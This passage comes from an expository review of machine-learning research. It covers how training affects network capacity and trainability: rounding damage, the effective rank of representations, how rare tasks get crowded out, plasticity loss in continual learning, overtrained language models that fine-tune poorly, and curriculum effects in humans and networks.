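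They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate at different points. Rounding did about the same damage after each reduction, whether the model had seen 12 billion or 100 billion tokens. When they repeated the earlier experiment with a learning rate that fell gradually throughout training, damage again increased with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short reduction, the damage rose more slowly for a 70-million-parameter model and didn't rise for the 160-million-parameter model.

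The proposed explanation is that as the learning rate falls, the weights seem to settle into a narrower valley of the loss, where a small change in any direction raises the loss more. Measurements of curvature support this but don't prove that it is the cause. Other changes to training also helped. Averaging the weights from several points in a run with a constant learning rate gave a better 3-bit model than any of the runs that reduced the learning rate, although the averaged model was worse before rounding.

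The amount of data may still matter. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the gap between 16-bit models and models trained with 4-bit weights and activations grows with more data. This partly supports Kumar and colleagues, but the setting is different because these models can adapt to the rounding as they learn.

The damage from rounding a model's weights is therefore a poor measure of how full the model is. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on stored facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced storage from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A 4-bit parameter has room for 2 bits of information, so the models must have stored the facts in a form that coarse rounding damages. Long training can also make a model harder to fine-tune, but this loss of trainability doesn't measure how much the model has stored.

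### Representations expand, then contract

Another way to look for shrinking is to measure how many directions a model's activations use. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They studied the Pythia models and OLMo-2, a family of open models from the research institute AI2.

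They recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of many passages, and calculated what share pᵢ of the variation lay along each independent direction. The effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 4 if the activations vary equally in four directions, and about 2.6 if one direction has 70% of the variation and the other three have 10% each.

Effective rank fell quickly at the start of training, when the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. It then grew by a factor of two to three, and later fell again. The loss decreased almost throughout. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of another expansion late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

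The second phase coincided with the models learning short phrases. Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with the frequencies of matching phrases, mostly five tokens or shorter, in the training data. The agreement peaked late in the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction that followed. Li and colleagues found correlations and don't claim to have shown that the change in rank caused the change in ability.

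The directions with little variation remained important despite the contraction. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. Removing only those ten directions left accuracy at 84.9%.

A simplified model suggests why effective rank can fall while a network is still learning. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on classes of very unequal frequency, with fewer dimensions in its activations than there were classes. The network first learned to separate the common classes, and its effective rank rose. When it began to separate the rare ones, it had no unused dimensions left, so it encoded much of the new information in directions that were already strong. Its effective rank then fell, even though it could distinguish more classes. This fall did not occur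 when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions.

The effective rank of a model's activations can also rise again after falling. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose during fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, then fell again during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The rank therefore describes the complexity of the model's current solution, and a lower rank doesn't mean the model can store less.

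### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

If a model has too little room for everything in its training data, training has to determine what it keeps. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this first in a linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has a set of features, and the tasks share the network's neurons. The value of storing a feature is

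frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Huang and colleagues proved that the best network with N neurons keeps the N features with the highest values. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another makes up 5%, and each has features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Feature | Value for the common task | Value for the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.950 | 0.050 |
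| Second | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network with four neurons should use all of them for the common task. A fifth neuron should go to the rare task's first feature, because 0.050 is more than 0.038. The four-neuron network can represent that feature, and would keep it if the rare task made up 6% of the examples. More data in the same proportions would not help the network keep it. In experiments with 32 tasks, training ten times longer didn't lower the loss further.

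The small network learns something from a rare example but soon forgets it. In the four-neuron case, a few rare examples may turn one neuron towards the rare feature. The network then makes more errors on the common task, and the next common examples turn the neuron back. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

A large network escapes the loop because it has nearly finished learning the common tasks. Their combined gradient is at most

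2√(vr)

where v is the value of the strongest common feature and r is the total value of the common features that the network hasn't yet captured. As r approaches zero, so does the gradient, and common examples stop overwriting the rare feature. Gradient starvation works the other way round, because there an easy feature removes the error on the very examples that would have taught the network a hard one. Here the rare task has its own examples, and they still produce a large error.

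To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost almost all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough for later batches to add to it.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text, using 100 randomly chosen tokens as symbols. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Task frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches.

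Larger models learned the tasks even when examples appeared much less often in training than smaller models needed. They also did better on examples left out of training, so they had learned the rules as well as memorising examples. Models ended with a higher loss on the comparison task when they received 100 examples together every 100 batches than when they received one example in every batch.

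The gradients give some evidence that interference was the reason. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the task. An alignment of zero means that ordinary text pushes the weights neither towards the task nor away from it. The alignment was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text disturbed those neurons much more from one batch to the next.

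Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar competition when they mixed biographies with useless text. With seven times as many useless tokens as useful ones, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as many facts as models trained without the useless text. Even after 1,000 repetitions, they stored only about three-quarters as many as the models without useless text had stored after 100. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage raised the number of facts stored after 100 repetitions to half of what models stored without the useless text. The token added no meaningful capacity, so most of the original loss must have come from how training used the capacity the models already had.

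The extra capacity of a large model is therefore useful for learning rare things, as Feldman and Zhang argued for unusual images. The evidence from language models is limited to two artificial tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues varied task complexity only in the linear network. They note that a larger model may not be the most efficient remedy, since a smaller one might learn the same task if given more examples of it in training.

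## Learning something new after training

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function and still differ in how well they learn. Suppose both output zero for every input. One has ordinary hidden neurons but outgoing weights of zero, so gradient descent can change those weights. In the other, every hidden neuron's weighted sum is negative for every input, so the hidden weights receive no gradient. Training can therefore make a network harder to train further without changing its architecture.

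### Fitting one random target after another

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measure trainability by giving a network random functions to learn. They start from its current weights, train it on a random target f for a fixed number of steps, and record the squared error that remains. Averaged over inputs x and targets f, this is

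C = E_f E_x [(g(x) − f(x))²]

where g is the network after the extra training. Lyle and colleagues call this measure target-fitting capacity, although a larger C means a larger error and therefore less capacity. Its value depends on the number of steps and the kind of target, so a network doesn't have a single target-fitting capacity.

In their main test, they trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images, replacing the labels with the outputs of a second network that had random weights. After a fixed amount of training, they gave the second network new random weights and continued training the first from where it had stopped. They repeated this for 30 targets. The networks fitted later targets less well than earlier ones, and the smallest declined most, but networks with about a million parameters, or a thousand per image, improved.

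Lyle and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a program has to keep learning new targets because its estimates of future reward change as it improves. They saved copies of three programs at different stages of learning to play Atari video games, then trained each copy on random targets for 50,000 steps. In most games, later copies did modestly worse than earlier ones. In games with rare rewards, the activations of some networks collapsed into a few directions or shrank almost to zero. This damage isn't always permanent, since one program recovered from such a collapse and only then learned a version of Pong.

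Their remedy gives the network some extra outputs and penalises it when those outputs move away from multiples of their starting values. This improved results on average across 57 Atari games but slowed learning in a few. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the slowdown, and in some games removed it.

### Two thousand image tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran much longer sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, where plasticity means trainability. In each task, a convolutional network had to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes, was tested on 200 new ones, and moved on to another pair. The researchers reset the output layer for each pair but left the other weights alone. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network is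 learning less well.

Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear classifier trained from scratch on each pair.

In another experiment, an 18-layer ResNet learned five CIFAR-100 classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. The images from earlier classes stayed in the training set, so the network was unlikely to forget them. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to benefit less from further training, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

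This supports the strong version of the shrinking picture in one respect, since training left the network less able to learn than it was at the start. But training removed more than surplus capacity, because the older network did worse than the fresh one on the task it was learning, with the same architecture and images.

During the decline, more neurons in the CIFAR-100 network became inactive, meaning they responded to fewer than 1% of inputs. The rank of the activations also fell. Dohare and colleagues measured rank as the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the activations' total strength. For example, if four directions have strengths of 50, 30, 19.5 and 0.5, the rank is 3, because the first three add up to 99.5% of the total.

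They found the same decline on MNIST when they scrambled the pixels in a new way for each of 800 tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that with a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the neurons had died by the end. Small networks lost the most plasticity, but even networks with 10,000 neurons per layer lost some.

This can happen even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant to walk on a surface with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt. The data still changed, though, because the ant's behaviour determined what it experienced.

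### Resetting little-used neurons

Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity by replacing neurons that contribute little. They call the method continual backpropagation, after the standard algorithm for calculating gradients. It adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. Give each neuron a score, which is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A neuron with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 scores 0.25.
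2. At regular intervals, choose the neuron with the lowest score in each layer, ignoring neurons that the method replaced recently.
3. Give that neuron new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

Because its outgoing weights start at zero, the new neuron doesn't disturb what the network already computes. Replacement can be very slow. In the 512-neuron last hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the method replaced about one neuron every 200 steps. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity, and almost no neurons stayed inactive. The method reuses low-scoring neurons that pruning would delete.

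Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough for continual learning and that networks need a lasting source of randomness, but their results are more mixed. On the ImageNet pairs, weight decay without added randomness let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On CIFAR-100, the network that lost plasticity already had weight decay. Weight decay evidently helps in some settings but is too weak, or not enough by itself, in others. Three popular methods, Adam, dropout and normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse.

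### Why networks become hard to train

*SingularClip* (2026) describes two possible causes other than inactive neurons. Gradients accumulated on earlier tasks can point the wrong way for the current one. Weights also tend to grow during training, which can slow learning in networks that normalise their activations. Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged but halves their gradient, so each step is half as large, and a quarter as large relative to the weights.

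According to *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), researchers have also attributed lost plasticity to activations that collapse into few directions and to a loss function that has become flat in most directions. But the paper also describes counterexamples from 2024 in which common warning signs, including inactive neurons, low rank and large weights, were misleading. These signs can therefore appear in a network that has lost little plasticity, or be absent from one that has lost it.

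Sudden changes of task also contribute to plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Artificially blending one task into the next can help even when the real change is abrupt. Experiments that switch abruptly between unrelated tasks thousands of times are therefore unusually harsh tests.

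### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, starting with English and then Chinese, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

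At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Later, every model began to learn it more slowly. The effect was fairly small, and it started later in larger models. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before it appeared was about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. By this formula, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with 1 billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested, and the formula doesn't fit all the smaller models closely.

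The three smallest models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause. None of the usual symptoms explained the decline. More than 95% of the neurons in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model were inactive, but a 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse without a rise in its share of inactive neurons. The researchers suggest trying stronger weight decay, which another 2026 study found improved plasticity but also raised the pretraining loss.

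### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether longer pretraining always improves a language model's performance after fine-tuning. They took copies of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data.

Springer and colleagues compared copies of a model pretrained on different amounts of text. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining did better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models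 pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training data. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

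The two-layer linear network with components of strength 4 and 1 helps explain why. Learning a component of strength s lowers the squared error by s². But adding noise of variance γ² to every weight then causes additional error of 2dγ²s, where d is the number of inputs and outputs. With d = 2 and γ² = 0.5:

| Component | Error removed by learning it | Extra error caused by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 | 16 | 8 |
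| Strength 1 | 1 | 2 |

Learning the strong component helps the network even if its weights are later disturbed, while learning the weak component helps only if they are not, and otherwise makes the network worse. Gradient descent learns strong components first, so it reaches components like the weak one if training runs long enough.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a loss of trainability. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as one, and point out that their formula roughly matches when the problem appeared in OLMo-1B. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) argues almost the opposite, that overtrained models both learn new features and forget old ones more readily. Springer's results partly support each view. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining did not harm its performance on the image task, but the model lost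 more of its other abilities. When they trained it on instruction data, longer pretraining lowered performance on the new task itself.

Results from the small models suggest that forgetting is the more common problem. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these models on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate for the new task each time. Very long pretraining eventually worsened predictions of the original web text for four of the datasets and performance on the new task for two.

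The fine-tuning method also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when fine-tuning moves gradually from the pretraining loss to the new one, or when it mixes in some pretraining data throughout. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) supports the original finding, since longer pretraining also made OLMo models less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

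The learning-rate schedule may still account for part of the effect, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found for the damage from rounding weights. In Springer's controlled runs, the rate fell gradually throughout training. Repeating those runs with a constant rate and a short final reduction would show whether the schedule also matters for fine-tuning.

### Unused abilities and overwritten ones

Fine-tuning can make an ability disappear from a model's behaviour without removing it from the weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) studies this with artificial tasks that follow exact rules. In one setting, fine-tuning raised accuracy on a new task from 5% to 100% and lowered accuracy on the old task from 99.9% to 9%. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually leaves the old abilities largely in place despite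 such drops, because a little further training on a task that needs them quickly restores them.

We can't tell from an accuracy of 9% whether the model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. A better test is to compare how fast the model relearns the task with how fast a fresh model learns it. Retraining only the last layer can also help distinguish the two, as it did for networks that had relied on the backgrounds of bird photographs.

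Whether an unused ability persists also depends on the size of the network. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task from wide and narrow networks, and the narrow ones suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what the network learned from an old one. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) attributes catastrophic forgetting mainly to conflicting gradients, where a step that lowers the loss on the new task raises it on the old one. Changes to the output layer also contribute because they can move the boundaries between old classes.

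We can use the model with two weights to see when a conflict arises. Suppose it has learned w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, with weights (1, 2). We now train it on one new example, without the old one.

| New example | Weights after training | Prediction for the old example (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 2 and −1, target 10 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Inputs 1 and 1, target 5 | (2, 3) | 8 |

When the new example has inputs 2 and −1, gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the old prediction, so the model still fits the old example without retraining on it. When the inputs are 1 and 1, the update also changes the old prediction, and the model forgets the old example. The weights (5, 0) would have fit both examples, but nothing in the new training data favoured them over weights that fit only the new one.

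The model has forgotten something here without losing any plasticity, because it can relearn the old example as easily as it learned it the first time. A network can also lose plasticity without forgetting. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the network kept training on the old classes but got worse at learning as new ones were added.

Weight decay can also remove an ability that no new task conflicts with, as it did when networks ungrokked modular addition.

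### Simple rules before exceptions

Learning a simple task can make a later, more complicated one harder to learn. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, using drawings of bugs that differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. Each feature had two forms, giving eight bugs. One feature was enough to sort six of them into good and bad, but the other two were exceptions.

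The researchers asked 207 people to learn the categories over 240 trials, with feedback after each one. Everyone saw each bug equally often, in one of three orders. The researchers also trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on each person's exact sequence. They used the answers on a final test to estimate who had learned the rule and its exceptions, and who had learned only the rule.

| Order of training | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
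|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then more and more exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match people's accuracy, so some of the resemblance is by design. But starting with the rule improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. Part of this advantage came from training on many exceptions just before the test. When they added a final block with the same mixture of examples for every network, the advantage fell from 6.3 points to 4.0.

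They propose that learning the rule compresses a learner's internal representation, and that introducing exceptions in this order helps expand it again. They measured the networks' participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. Networks that started with the rule ended with a slightly higher ratio than those that saw the same mixture throughout (2.37 compared with 2.27). Across all the networks, those with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate on exceptions.

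A second experiment, with 1,027 people and matching networks, tested the idea more directly by compressing the representations beforehand. Half of the learners started with a task that needed only one feature, and the other half started with a task that required combining two. The networks' participation ratios were 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the two-feature task. Both groups then learned the rule with exceptions.

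Starting with the rule raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature task and by 1.8 points after the two-feature task. People also benefited more after the one-feature task. By the end of training, starting with the rule had raised the share of people who used the rule and its exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8%, compared with a rise from 51.4% to 73.4% after the two-feature task.

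When the researchers froze the hidden layer so that its representation could not compress, the earlier task no longer affected how much the order helped. This is good evidence that compression caused the difference between the two groups of networks. But the order raised accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points even in the frozen networks, so expanding a compressed representation can't be the only way the order helps.

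Rubruck and colleagues inferred compression in people from reaction times, so the evidence is indirect. People who slowed down mainly when the relevant feature changed had presumably learned to ignore the other two. They later benefited more from starting with the rule.

### When trimming is useful

Lyle and colleagues point out that compression can help a network generalise on its current task while making it harder to learn later ones. For example, the networks that began with the one-feature task reached 95% accuracy with activations that varied in almost a single direction, so dropping the other two features suited that task well. It became a disadvantage only when those features began to matter. With the same mixture of rule and exceptions throughout, these networks got 70.8% of the exceptions right by the end, compared with 73.8% for networks that had started with the two-feature task.

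The inactive neurons in Dohare's CIFAR-100 network were not a useful adaptation of this kind, because the network still had classes to learn and learned them better when continual backpropagation put those neurons back into use.
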